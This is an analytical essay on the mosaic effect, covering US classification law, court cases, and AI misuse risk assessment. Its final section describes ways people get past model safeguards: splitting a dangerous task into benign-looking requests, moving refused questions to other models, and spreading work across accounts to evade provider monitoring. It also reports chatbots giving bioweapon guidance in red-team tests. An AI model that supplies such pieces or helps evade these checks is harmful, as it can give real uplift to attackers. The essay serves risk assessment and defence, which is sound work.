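# The mosaic effect in intelligence classification and in assessments of AI misuse risk

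## What the mosaic effect is and when a compilation becomes classified

The mosaic effect occurs when items that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive when combined. The name comes from the art form, in which single-coloured tiles together form a picture. US officials have built a legal argument on this effect, known as "mosaic theory", mainly to justify withholding records that look innocuous individually.

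Three pieces of everyday information are enough to produce the mosaic effect. An office worker's automatic email reply gives the dates of a two-week holiday, a public directory lists the worker's home address, and a relative posts a photograph of the whole family at the airport. A burglar who sees all three knows which house is empty and for how long.

A satellite photograph of a field may need no protection by itself. But if it comes with the date, time, coordinates and the satellite's orbit, a foreign analyst can see what American intelligence was watching and estimate when the satellite will pass over again. The link between the photograph and these details is sensitive, and US rules treat links of this kind as grounds for classifying a compilation.

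The term has other uses in privacy research (identifying people by joining datasets), in search-and-seizure law (whether prolonged police tracking amounts to a search) and in securities law (how far analysts may combine public and non-public facts about a company).

### What classification is and who may do it

Classifying information means formally determining that its unauthorized release could damage national security, and restricting access to it. In the United States, presidents set most of the rules by executive order. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, the most notable exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

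The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classification and was still in force in late 2026. In August of that year, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the classification rules "are defined by Executive Order 13526". In a March notice, ISOO (2026) told agencies to follow the same order when they put classified material on AI systems. ISOO's list of notices (2026), whose latest entry is dated November 4, includes no notice of an amendment or a successor.

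The order sets three classification levels based on the harm officials expect from a leak: Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". To see classified material, a person must have a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the contents, according to *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, a US Department of Defense training sheet.

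Few people may classify something for the first time. The power belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials who have received it from them in writing. The order's name for such a person is an "original classification authority". Four conditions must hold before one of them acts:

- the person deciding holds that authority;
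- the government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced;
- the information belongs to one of eight subject areas, among them military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and the vulnerabilities of installations;
- the official judges that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause damage, and can identify or describe that damage.

An official who significantly doubts the need to classify information must leave it unclassified. No one may classify information to hide a violation of law or to prevent embarrassment to an agency.

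Most classification is derivative, which means that employees carry existing markings over to new documents when they copy or summarize classified material or apply a written classification guide. This requires no original classification authority. Agencies made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year for which the Knight First Amendment Institute could find government-wide counts. With more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one, the person who first notices that individually harmless documents reveal a secret when combined will usually have no authority to classify the combination.

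### The two-part test in section 1.7(e)

A compilation is a collection of existing unclassified items that officials judge as a whole. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's order lets them classify one if the combined information reveals "an additional association or relationship" that passes two tests:

1. The added association or relationship must itself meet the standards for classification. All four conditions above apply to it, including a subject on the list and a harm that the official can describe.
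2. The individual items must not already reveal it.

Both parts of the rule concern what a reader could learn from the combination, so a thousand unclassified pages that support no new inference stay unclassified. An official who finds both parts satisfied "may" classify the compilation but need not. The DoD training sheet gives employees a much looser version, in which unclassified data may "become classified" if someone aggregates it. An employee who had read only that sheet could easily conclude that quantity alone can make a compilation classified.

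ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the binding directive that implements the order, specifies who applies the test. If guidance from an original authority already covers the combination, an employee can mark the compilation derivatively. If the compilation reveals a "new aspect" that seems to meet the criteria, the employee must refer it to an original authority for a decision. That official need not write down the expected damage at the time, but must be able to describe it and defend the decision in writing if someone later challenges the classification.

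### Quist's objection

Well before the present order, people disagreed about whether officials should classify compilations at all. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, made the most careful argument against the practice. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), he separated compilations by what the compiler contributes.

Some compilers add nothing of substance. Quist's examples are a township map that shows who owns each parcel of land, drawn from public records; a table of road distances between all the cities in a state; and a list of the titles of every report that an agency sent to the government's technical information service in a year. These are useful because someone has gathered and arranged the facts, but clerical staff could produce them, and they contain nothing beyond what was in the sources. Other compilers add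 "substantive value", meaning new information or expert judgement. Specialists do this when they pick the reliable measurements for a handbook of chemistry and physics, or when they comment in a review article on which results to trust.

Quist proposed that a clerical compilation should always stay unclassified if every component, including contextual information, is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. If an expert has added something, officials should ask whether the addition is secret, either in itself or through its connection with the rest, as they would for any other document.

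His main reason is what classifiers call the keystone principle. If a secret photograph is cut into puzzle pieces and every piece is unclassified, anyone can collect them and rebuild the photograph, so at least one key piece must be classified. So when a set of unclassified items reveals a secret, someone wrongly left a key item unclassified, and the remedy is to classify it. Quist quotes a 1959 bulletin of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that then ran the US nuclear programme, which applied this principle to shipping and production records. Each record showed a trivial quantity, but enough of them together showed a significant total. The commission decided to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

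He adds the practical argument that an adversary who can lawfully obtain the items can compile them without help, so secrecy burdens the government without protecting anything. Classifiers also lose credibility when they mark as secret information that anyone can look up, and they need that credibility to protect the secrets they can keep. In 1956, a committee of former senior defense officials had complained that the Pentagon was trying "to do the impossible" by classifying such compilations.

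Quist's arithmetical argument is weaker. He reasons that unclassified information by definition causes zero damage on release, and that any number of zeros sums to zero. This assumes that the damage from releasing two items together equals the sum of the damage from releasing each alone, but the mosaic effect is the claim that releasing them together can cause more. Quist can reply that his rule covers only compilations in which no sensitive association arises. The arithmetic then holds, but the rule doesn't cover the disputed cases.

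Quist does accept that associations can be secret. He treats it as a separate and long-settled matter that context can properly make normally unclassified information classified. The satellite photograph is one example, because the secret is the connection between an image and an orbit. Another is a list of National Security Council memoranda. Their titles were unclassified, but the list gave them in chronological order with dates, and a foreign analyst could have used it to work out how the White House reacted to world events. Quist counts the dates as information that the compiler added. The added information can also be the fact that a collection is complete. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, which Quist also cites, indicates that this fact can be classified even when no entry in the collection is.

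The Department of Defense took the opposing view that, in unusual circumstances, a combination of unclassified items can supply an "added factor" that justifies classifying the whole. Two federal appeals courts accepted this view in the 1980s. Section 1.7(e) now settles the formal question largely in the department's favour, because officials may classify a compilation and leave every part unclassified. But the power applies only when the compilation reveals an added "association or relationship", which is close to what Quist had conceded. The remaining disagreement is over what to protect. Quist would find the keystone and protect it, whereas the order lets officials protect the compilation while its parts stay in circulation. That helps only if outsiders would struggle to assemble the parts themselves.

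Sometimes no single item makes a compilation classified. In a hypothetical that Quist takes from a 1982 article, the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say what status a list of 23 should have, or of 498, or of 499. Quist ran into the same problem when he asked whether many Confidential items could add up to a Secret one. Suppose a leaked Confidential item does 1 unit of damage and a leaked Secret item does 100. Then 100 different Confidential items would do as much damage as one Secret item, so a compilation of them should be Secret. Quist thought this rule was sound in theory but advised against adopting it, because an employee cleared only for Confidential information could properly read one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and would then hold information above that clearance.

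Quist also rejected an exception for effort. On his account, a compilation that gives an adversary no new information should stay unclassified, even if it would save the adversary years of labour. Officials do classify obtainable scientific data to deny adversaries that saving, he wrote, but only where getting the data takes expertise, and clerical labour alone does not justify secrecy. He noted that trade secret law and the majority view in copyright law also give no protection to mere effort in collecting public facts.

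### A worked example

Suppose the State Department runs a guest house, and three department offices each hold a routine, unclassified document. The kitchen has an order for twelve dinners a night from May 3 to May 5. The language service has a roster that sends two interpreters of Ruritanian, a fictional language, to the guest house on those days. The motor pool has a booking for a minibus from a small airfield to the guest house on the morning of May 3. A clerk puts all three documents in one folder.

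Anyone who opens the folder can infer that a Ruritanian party is coming for talks that neither government has announced. This added relationship meets the first part of the test because it concerns foreign relations, which is on the list of subjects, and the information belongs to the government. An official can also describe the damage, since Ruritania agreed to talks only in private and would cancel if they became public. The folder meets the second part because no single sheet reveals the visit. The kitchen order doesn't mention a country, the minibus booking doesn't list a nationality, and the roster lists a language but could refer to training, which interpreters also attend at the guest house. An original classification authority may therefore classify the folder, and the three sheets can stay unclassified.

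If both governments had announced the talks in April, with the dates and the place, the folder would support the same inference, but its release would do no damage that anyone could describe. It would therefore fail the first part and stay unclassified. If the talks were still secret but the roster carried the heading "Private talks, Ruritanian delegation", the folder would fail the second part, because the roster alone would reveal the secret. The official should then classify the roster.

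Quist would probably object even to the version that passes, because the roster is the keystone and removing the language from it would protect the visit with almost no drawback. Classifying the folder would not stop an outsider who can get the three sheets from three separate offices. Section 1.7(e) does not separately require officials to check for this. It matters only under the first part, when they estimate how much damage releasing the folder would add.

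People who assess AI models also face the question of whether pieces of information that are harmless separately can be harmful together, because a user can ask a model many innocuous questions and combine the answers. Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the other means available to them. Single-answer scoring means rating each model answer separately for harm, refusal or correctness.

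## How to test a claim that harmless facts add up to a secret

US courts have judged mosaic claims since the 1970s and have usually ruled for the government. Most of these cases arose when the government wanted to withhold information from a lawsuit or from someone who had requested it.

### Halkin v. Helms

In the 1970s, a group of 27 people and organizations that had campaigned against the Vietnam War sued three telegraph companies and officials of the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies. They alleged that the NSA, which collects foreign communications, had intercepted their international messages without warrants. A Senate committee had already publicly described two NSA programmes. In MINARET, other agencies gave the NSA names to watch for, and its computers picked out messages that contained them. Over time, the lists included about 1,200 Americans. In SHAMROCK, the telegraph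 companies gave the NSA copies of telegrams that entered or left the country.

To continue their suit, the plaintiffs needed the NSA to admit or deny that it had acquired their messages. The Secretary of Defense refused, invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. He said that confirming whose messages the NSA had would expose its current capabilities. The plaintiffs replied that a yes or no, without the messages themselves, would not show which circuits the NSA monitored or how.

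The case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Writing for the court in *Halkin v. Helms*, Robb (1978) called the plaintiffs' argument "naive" and explained what a foreign government could infer. That government would know which circuits had carried its exchanges with the plaintiffs. If it had corresponded with several of them, it could compare those whose messages the NSA had acquired with those whose messages the NSA had not. If five plaintiffs had reached Hanoi by cable through Paris and four by radio through Stockholm, and the NSA admitted to having messages from the first five only, Hanoi would know to avoid the cable.

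Robb then compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic", in which thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces reveal how the whole operates. He held that judges owe such claims "utmost deference" and need find only a "reasonable danger" that evidence would expose military secrets. After reading secret affidavits, the court upheld the privilege for both programmes. This reversed part of the ruling by the trial judge, who had thought that confirming an interception would do no further harm because Congress had published so much about SHAMROCK.

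Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, made the same objection. In another lawsuit, the NSA had admitted acquiring six of a man's messages and had disclosed where they came from. Bazelon had also read the secret affidavits, and thought his colleagues could have accepted them only by ignoring what was already public. Robb answered that the government may disclose such a fact in one case and withhold it in another.

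Robb's inference about circuits is specific enough to check. But it depends on a foreign government having dealt with several plaintiffs, and an answer about only one plaintiff would have revealed much less. He also did not estimate how likely anyone was to compare the answers.

### How the theory spread

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions, including Exemption 1 for properly classified information. In 1974, Congress amended the act so that judges could decide for themselves whether an agency had classified a record properly. Mosaic claims made that review harder, because a judge cannot tell from a harmless-looking page alone what someone could learn by combining it with other information. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit compared intelligence information to a jigsaw puzzle, in which a piece of no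 obvious importance may help to place the others.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials became more secretive. That October, as Ristroph and Jaffer recount in *Security's Province in a Democratic Society*, the attorney general told agencies to withhold records wherever they had a sound legal basis. Until then, agencies had released records unless they could foresee harm. They also began to assert the mosaic theory more aggressively after the attacks, according to the legal scholar David Pozen, who wrote the first detailed study of it in 2005.

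Pozen told WNYC Studios that year that the most egregious example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, a case about access to deportation hearings rather than a FOIA case. The government had closed a category of these hearings to the press and public, arguing that scattered details from them could help terrorists. The court accepted this argument for all the hearings together and did not ask what any one of them might reveal.

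Pozen knew of only one FOIA case in which a mosaic claim was defeated, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter wanted summary statistics on how often the FBI used warrants that let agents search a place without immediately telling the target. The government said adversaries could study the pattern and adapt. The judge did his own analysis, found the argument too weak and ordered the release.

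Other judges have let agencies withhold totals. In February 2026, according to FOIA Advisor, a federal judge let the FBI withhold how much it paid Twitter each quarter from 2016 to 2023 for handling legal requests, although the public knows that the FBI makes such requests. One possible distinction is that quarterly figures for a single company could show criminals when the FBI's attention to that platform rose or fell, whereas an individual suspect could learn very little from a summary of searches.

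### A later case: the FBI's search slips

A long dispute over FBI paperwork led to a more precise mosaic claim. When FBI staff process a FOIA request, they use a "search slip" to record the files they find. Ryan Shapiro, a historian of national security, and three other requesters asked for the slips and similar records from earlier requests.

FOIA lets the FBI answer "no records" in some sensitive cases even when it has records. Suppose a gang leader suspects that one of ten associates is an informant. He requests the FBI's file on each and receives ten identical "no records" replies. He then requests the ten search slips, which show what each search found. Nine show that the search found nothing, and the tenth either lists a file or is withheld by the FBI. Together the results identify the informant, even though each empty slip is harmless on its own.

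The FBI at first withheld all such processing records from the previous 25 years if they concerned requests for investigative files. *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that Judge Randolph Moss had rejected this policy as inconsistent with FOIA. Lawfare reported that he allowed a narrower version in 2017. Under Exemption 7(E), which protects law-enforcement techniques, the FBI could withhold slips case by case if a skilled requester could use them to build a mosaic. This protects the informant only if the FBI also withholds some empty slips, because otherwise each refusal would reveal a sensitive case. In *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2020), Moss ordered the FBI to give him some of the remaining records to inspect privately.

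### Operation Mosaic

In a test called "Operation Mosaic", the FBI checked whether its own releases produced mosaics. William Webster, then the bureau's director, described the test in a 1982 article, which Light's complaint in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2016) quotes. FBI staff reviewed material released under FOIA, from which the bureau had removed whatever it thought sensitive. They found that someone could combine innocuous details with records released at another time, or with personal knowledge, to gain clues to a source's identity or an investigation's extent. Webster added that FBI analysts "have no way of knowing what information each requester possesses".

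This is thin evidence that the mosaic effect can occur in carefully edited releases. Webster wrote of "clues" but did not report that the reviewers had identified anyone. If they already knew who the sources were, they may have noticed hints that an outsider would miss. In *Operation Mosaic*, a request for the FBI's records of the test, Gradecki (2016) wrote that the test's details and results had never become public. The FBI replied that it had no documents matching the request. So outsiders cannot tell how many releases the staff reviewed, or how often the pieces fitted together.

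Shapiro, who alleges that the FBI ran the test partly to persuade Congress to limit FOIA, had asked for the same records in 2014. The bureau told him that it had found nothing. He then requested the paperwork on his own requests and received a search slip that listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive. FBI staff said that closer review showed the files were either irrelevant or lawfully destroyed.

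In December 2019, the D.C. Circuit ruled largely in Shapiro's favour in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. Judge Williams held that the FBI had not adequately explained why the files were irrelevant or how it knew that some no longer existed. A separate search for the phrase "Operation Mosaic" had found five files. Two concerned human trafficking and a business with "Mosaic" in its name. The FBI said only that the other three contained "counterintelligence and organized crime information". Shapiro pointed out that Webster's article had said the mosaic effect was perhaps greatest in those two areas. The court agreed that this called for a fuller explanation and sent the case back to the trial judge. It did not rule on whether the mosaic theory was sound or whether the FBI had used it properly.

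Shapiro's argument was itself a small mosaic, because he combined a bland phrase in an affidavit with a sentence published decades earlier to infer that the files might be the ones he wanted.

### Description and argument

In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) separates the theory as a description from its use as an argument. The description, that insignificant information may become significant in combination, is uncontroversial. The theory becomes controversial when it is used as a reason for the government to withhold records, silence people or collect information about them.

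Any fact might become significant when combined with some other fact, so an agency needs more than that possibility to show which records it should withhold. Pozen's criticism rests on this point. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he accepts that the theory is "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and invite abuse. A requester cannot prove that no unknown adversary holds a fact that would make the record revealing. Pozen told WNYC Studios that this makes the theory attractive to agencies whose other grounds for secrecy are weak. He also argued that people always combine new information with what they know, so judges should review a mosaic claim as they would any other.

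The claim becomes even broader if future releases count as possible pieces. Salon (2013) reported that the FBI argued that year that Shapiro's many requests for records on animal-rights activists together formed a mosaic whose release could "significantly and irreparably damage national security". The requests covered about 350,000 pages. The lawyer Kel McClanahan, quoted by Free Government Information, objected that the theory is "designed to be retrospective". An agency can check a record against what is already public, but it could always imagine a future document that would make the record dangerous.

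### The government's reply

Adversaries do assemble fragments, and the US government does the same to them. In November 2005, US intelligence officials opened the Open Source Center to gather freely available material, from foreign news reports to slogans on T-shirts. Foreign services presumably try this too.

The government also argues that judges are badly placed to predict what an adversary could infer. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* collects rulings that only national security officials can see "the whole picture". In one, a judge deferred to the CIA's view that releasing more budget information, on top of what was already public, would give adversaries too much material for spotting trends. Courts have also discounted the opinions of former insiders, including an ambassador who had written some of the disputed records.

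This is a good reason to defer to officials about facts only they know, such as what a foreign service has already collected, but a weaker reason to defer to them about whether the conclusion follows from the pieces. An agency can show a judge the pieces in private and explain the inference, as the NSA had the chance to do in *Halkin*. If officials don't know what a requester already has, as Webster admitted, they also can't be confident that the requester will work out the secret.

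### What winning in court proves

Judges often accept secrecy claims without a good explanation. Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, graded the written justifications that agencies gave courts in Exemption 1 cases, where judges ask only whether a claim is "logical" or "plausible". Courts upheld 76.2% of the claims with substandard justifications, and the quality of the justification had no statistically significant effect on who won. These figures cover all kinds of Exemption 1 claims, not just mosaic claims, and a badly explained claim can still be correct. But an agency's win in court is weak evidence that harmless facts add up to a secret.

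Closer scrutiny can change the result. In one of Perlin's examples, the *Washington Post* sought 2,000 documents about the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Seven years into the case, a court-appointed expert examined a sample and questioned some of the secrecy claims. The Department of Defense then released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report.

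Perlin proposes a "probability reporting requirement" for agencies that want to withhold classified records. She argues that it would encourage more meaningful review by judges and make officials think harder about what needs to stay secret. Numbers would be especially useful for mosaic claims, because a plausible story can contain several doubtful steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an adversary has the other pieces, a 40% chance that it would then put them together with the new record, and a 50% chance that it would then draw the right conclusion. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. If there is also an independent 50% chance that the adversary learns the secret some other way, releasing the record matters only in the other half of cases, so it raises the chance that the adversary learns the secret by five percentage points. If exposing the secret would be catastrophic,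 that may be enough to justify withholding the record. Such estimates would be rough, but a judge could ask where each number came from.

### Five questions for a mosaic claim

A sound claim must answer five questions, in private if the answers are themselves secret:

1. **Which fact would the combination reveal?** "Intelligence capabilities" is too vague, whereas "the NSA monitors this cable" is a fact whose exposure someone can assess. The test for classifying a compilation also requires officials to identify what the combination adds.
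2. **Which pieces reveal it?** The claimant should name them and explain each step of the inference. The search-slip claim can do this. The closure of every hearing in *North Jersey Media* did not rest on any such account.
3. **Who could put the pieces together?** In *Halkin*, it was a foreign government that had corresponded with several plaintiffs. A gang leader needs fewer documents than a stranger does, because he already knows whom to suspect.
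4. **How probable is it?** The relevant figure is the increase that the release would cause, since an adversary may have other ways to learn the secret.
5. **Is the fact already known?** If so, release may do little further harm.

Courts apply a strict test to the fifth question. Under a 1990 ruling that the Department of Justice cites, information counts as officially acknowledged only if an earlier official disclosure matched it and was just as specific. Press reports and former officials' memoirs do not count, because official confirmation can turn a rumour into a certainty. But the test favours the government in mosaic cases, because officials may assume that an adversary has collected pieces from any source, while a requester who says the secret is already out must point to an official disclosure.

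Information people already have can still decide a case in practice. In *Weatherhead v. United States*, the US government fought as far as the Supreme Court to withhold a British Home Office letter. The requester then revealed that he already had a later letter from a British consul on the same subject. Britain stopped insisting on confidentiality, and the US government released the Home Office letter.

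## What carries over when the pieces are answers from an AI model

Writers on AI misuse make three different claims that describe something like the mosaic effect. A model may supply the pieces by answering many harmless-looking questions from one person. It may assemble pieces that other people have published, as an intelligence analyst would. Or a person may combine help from several models, none of which gave enough help alone. Writers often treat these claims as one, but each needs separate evidence.

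### A model supplies the pieces

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, moments after shooting himself. The blast slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). Police found that he had planned the attack partly with ChatGPT.

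He asked about explosives and ammunition, where to buy fireworks, and how to make a purchase without identifying himself. Reports of the police press conference differ on whether that purchase was a firearm (Scripps News' *Investigators*) or a phone (CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack*). The case is an imperfect example of the mosaic effect because only some of the questions, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, were innocuous by themselves. Those about quantities of explosive were less so.

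It is unclear whether the answers together gave him anything he lacked. The sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer", and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reported that some answers were crucial to the planning. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given only information that was already public, along with warnings against illegal activity. Both accounts could be true, because public information can still be crucial to someone who would not otherwise have found it.

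But Livelsberger was a special forces soldier who used consumer goods, including fireworks and camping fuel, and he could have looked up most of what he asked. Investigators also could not confirm what ignited the explosives, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's answers about ignition played any part. Police recovered his chat history and published a 78-page report on the attack ten months later, but The Black Vault's summary of it, *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion*, mentions no finding on whether the answers made a difference. ChatGPT most likely saved him some searching.

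Biosecurity experts have drawn more worrying answers from chatbots. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that a chatbot gave advice on planning a massacre to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test its product. Other scientists shared transcripts with detailed guidance on biological weapons. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) takes this reporting as a sign that chatbots may lower long-standing barriers to such attacks. The transcripts show that models will supply alarming pieces. But experts know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer, so their success doesn't show that a novice could collect and use the same pieces.

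### A model assembles pieces found elsewhere

Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, argued that foreign intelligence services could use language models to guess the words blacked out in US documents. Klein, a former chairman of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, pointed out that these models work by predicting missing text from context. A foreign service could train one further on leaked, stolen and declassified documents, and have it suggest likely words for each gap. The size of each black box would help, because it shows roughly how long the hidden text is. If an agency had released a document twice, with fewer redactions the second time, the model could also learn what officials tend to hide. Analysts would discard the bad guesses. Few analysts know American programmes well, so much of the gain would come from helping them get through far more documents.

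Klein doesn't use the word "mosaic", and he argues his point without testing it. But he suggests that before agencies publish a release, they test whether a model can recover the secrets in it. This would partly answer Pozen's complaint that mosaic claims are unfalsifiable. If a strong model that had all the plausible pieces could not recover the secret, the agency's claim would look weaker.

The assurance would be limited, as Klein acknowledges, because officials don't know which documents an adversary holds, and next year's models may succeed where this year's fail. Officials could cite future models to justify withholding almost anything. Klein himself calls a dramatic cut in transparency "deeply misguided".

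Researchers have since measured how well models assemble facts about private individuals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an AI agent that starts with a person's name and affiliation. It searches the web, picks out promising pages, extracts facts from them, and corrects or deletes earlier entries when new evidence contradicts them. After each round, the model draws conclusions from several sources together and uses the gaps in the profile to plan the next searches. The researchers ran the agent on 30 computer scientists who had consented, and checked the results by hand:

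| Method | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without web search | 4 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o with web search | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Without the web, GPT-4o got nothing right, so the pieces came from public pages and the model found and joined them. The agent using Gemini cost less than $3 per person. In a second trial, the agent found roughly 68 facts about each of 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds, taking about six minutes per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts. For one volunteer, it combined location tags and restaurant posts to work out a weekly commute, the location of the family home, and a rough income, none of which appeared in any single post.

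But these figures overstate the mosaic effect, because the table counts facts that a page states outright and facts that a reader can infer from one source, as well as conclusions that need several sources. Chen and colleagues distinguish these three kinds, and only the last is a mosaic. Computer scientists also have unusually many public pages, and the researchers treat the exposure they found as a likely upper bound. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, whereas the human experts made no errors.

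The researchers also instructed the models to refuse tasks that invade privacy. This blocked about 7% of GPT-4o's requests at one stage of the process and nothing elsewhere. Each step, such as extracting text from a page, resembles routine office work. Someone who rated the steps separately would probably allow most of them too.

### A person combines several models

Biosecurity writing about AI rarely uses the word "mosaic". The clearest use is in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The paper objects that uplift studies usually test one model at a time, whereas a real attacker could "exploit combinations of LLMs in a mosaic" to pool their abilities or get around any one model's safeguards.

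That sentence covers two advantages. A user could check one model's answer against another's, or use each for what it does best. They could also take a question that one model refuses to another that will answer it. Zhang and colleagues let novices use several models, but no group had only one model, so their trial can't show how much combining them added.

Other writers make similar arguments without using the word "mosaic". Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that an attacker can split a dangerous task into small, benign-looking requests. Aluna Labs' forum post *Why dual use risk bio matters now in LLMs* describes how ordinary requests for help can add up in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an agent operating specialized biological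 software may have capabilities that tests of the agent or the software alone would miss. Anyone who searches the biosecurity literature for "mosaic" will therefore miss most of the discussion.

### From "already revealed" to a baseline

A compilation qualifies for classification only if its individual items don't already reveal the secret. For AI models, the closest equivalent test is whether the person could have got the same help elsewhere. Much of the information in a model's answers is public, so this is usually a matter of degree. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) examines how far a model increases access to information beyond what is already easily available, for instance on the internet. This increase is often called "marginal risk", and it is measured against a baseline of what the same person could do without the model under test.

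Saved effort matters more under this comparison than it did for Quist, who thought a compilation should stay unclassified even if it spared an adversary years of labour. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) conclude that AI has so far given terrorists' planning and research "efficiency gains rather than novel capabilities". They mean this as reassurance, and for most attacks it probably is. But some people fail only because they run out of time or patience, and an efficiency gain could let them succeed. The article also stresses that terrorists prefer cheap and easy methods.

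The choice of baseline can also hide a large total effect. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models. Each could truthfully report that its model adds nothing to what the other nine provide, even if the ten together help a novice far more than the internet does. The ten reported effects would add up to zero, much as Quist's sum of harmless items did. An assessor therefore needs to compare the model with the other models available, to judge what restricting it would achieve, and with no AI at all, to judge how much AI has changed the risk.

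### Knowing a fact and being able to use it

In the intelligence cases, most of the harm occurs once an adversary knows the secret. If Hanoi learned which cable the NSA monitored, it could stop using the cable that day. But someone who has collected every published fact about a laboratory procedure may still be unable to carry it out because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily pass on in writing.

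Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, a US research organization, think that AI developers take too much comfort from this. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) describes their argument that what people call tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, many of which a model could put into words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but taught himself to make a bomb from online sources. He had to solve practical problems that written instructions didn't cover. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the standard laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

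The example only partly supports them. Breivik shows that a determined person can acquire practical skill without a teacher, but he did it in 2011, without a chatbot, so his case raises the baseline against which a model's help should be measured. One success also doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons, yet Glazzard and colleagues note that it has never demonstrated a serious operational capability.

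One advantage of a model over a stack of documents is that a user can describe a failure and ask what to try next. This probably replaces some of the help an experienced colleague would give. It helps less when a novice misses the detail that matters, because the model can work only from what the novice reports. Counting the facts a model gives out doesn't show how much of the gap this closes, which has to be tested empirically.

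### What a provider can see

Webster admitted that the FBI could not know what each requester already had. An AI company is better placed, because it can examine all the questions from one account together. Those questions may also reveal what the user intends. Livelsberger's questions about explosives, ammunition and anonymous purchases, taken together, look much more like preparation for an attack than most of them do individually, so the mosaic effect can help the defender. The company that held the conversations had a better chance than the police of flagging the prompts, though the Las Vegas sheriff doubted that any agency could have done so.

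The company still sees only part of the aggregated assistance, meaning all the help a person gets with one task across many questions, sessions or models. The same user may open a second account, go to a competitor, or run a freely downloadable model on a private computer. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that AI developers can't monitor the wider range of biological tools. It adds that warning signs from agents may be spread across many actions, such as running code and retrieving data, so developers need different monitoring for agents than for chatbots. Account-level monitoring, which checks a user's requests together over time, therefore works much better against someone who returns to one provider than against someone who spreads the work across accounts or models.

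### If every fact is a possible piece

Reviewers may miss dangerous combinations if they rate answers separately, but treating every fact as a possible piece could lead them to restrict most of biology. Pozen's complaint about government agencies also applies to this broader approach. The interview study *Virologist Opinions* warns that badly designed rules could limit the benefits of AI in biology without meaningfully reducing the risk. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends considering how much good and bad actors would each benefit from new information, which is a more demanding standard than asking whether anyone could conceivably misuse it.

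A large screening of biology papers shows how little separate ratings can establish. For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 preprints (papers posted before peer review) from bioRxiv. A keyword search for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms narrowed these to 2,361. An AI model then rated the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent three times each, scoring them from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It flagged the 232 papers whose average score reached 3 on at least one criterion.

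The 23% flagged share applies only to papers that the keywords selected. If the same share held for all 2,361 of them, about 550 papers would be flagged, or roughly 1% of the original collection. One criterion is whether the research involves a pathogen that could spread widely among people, so a vaccine study could presumably be flagged for its subject alone.

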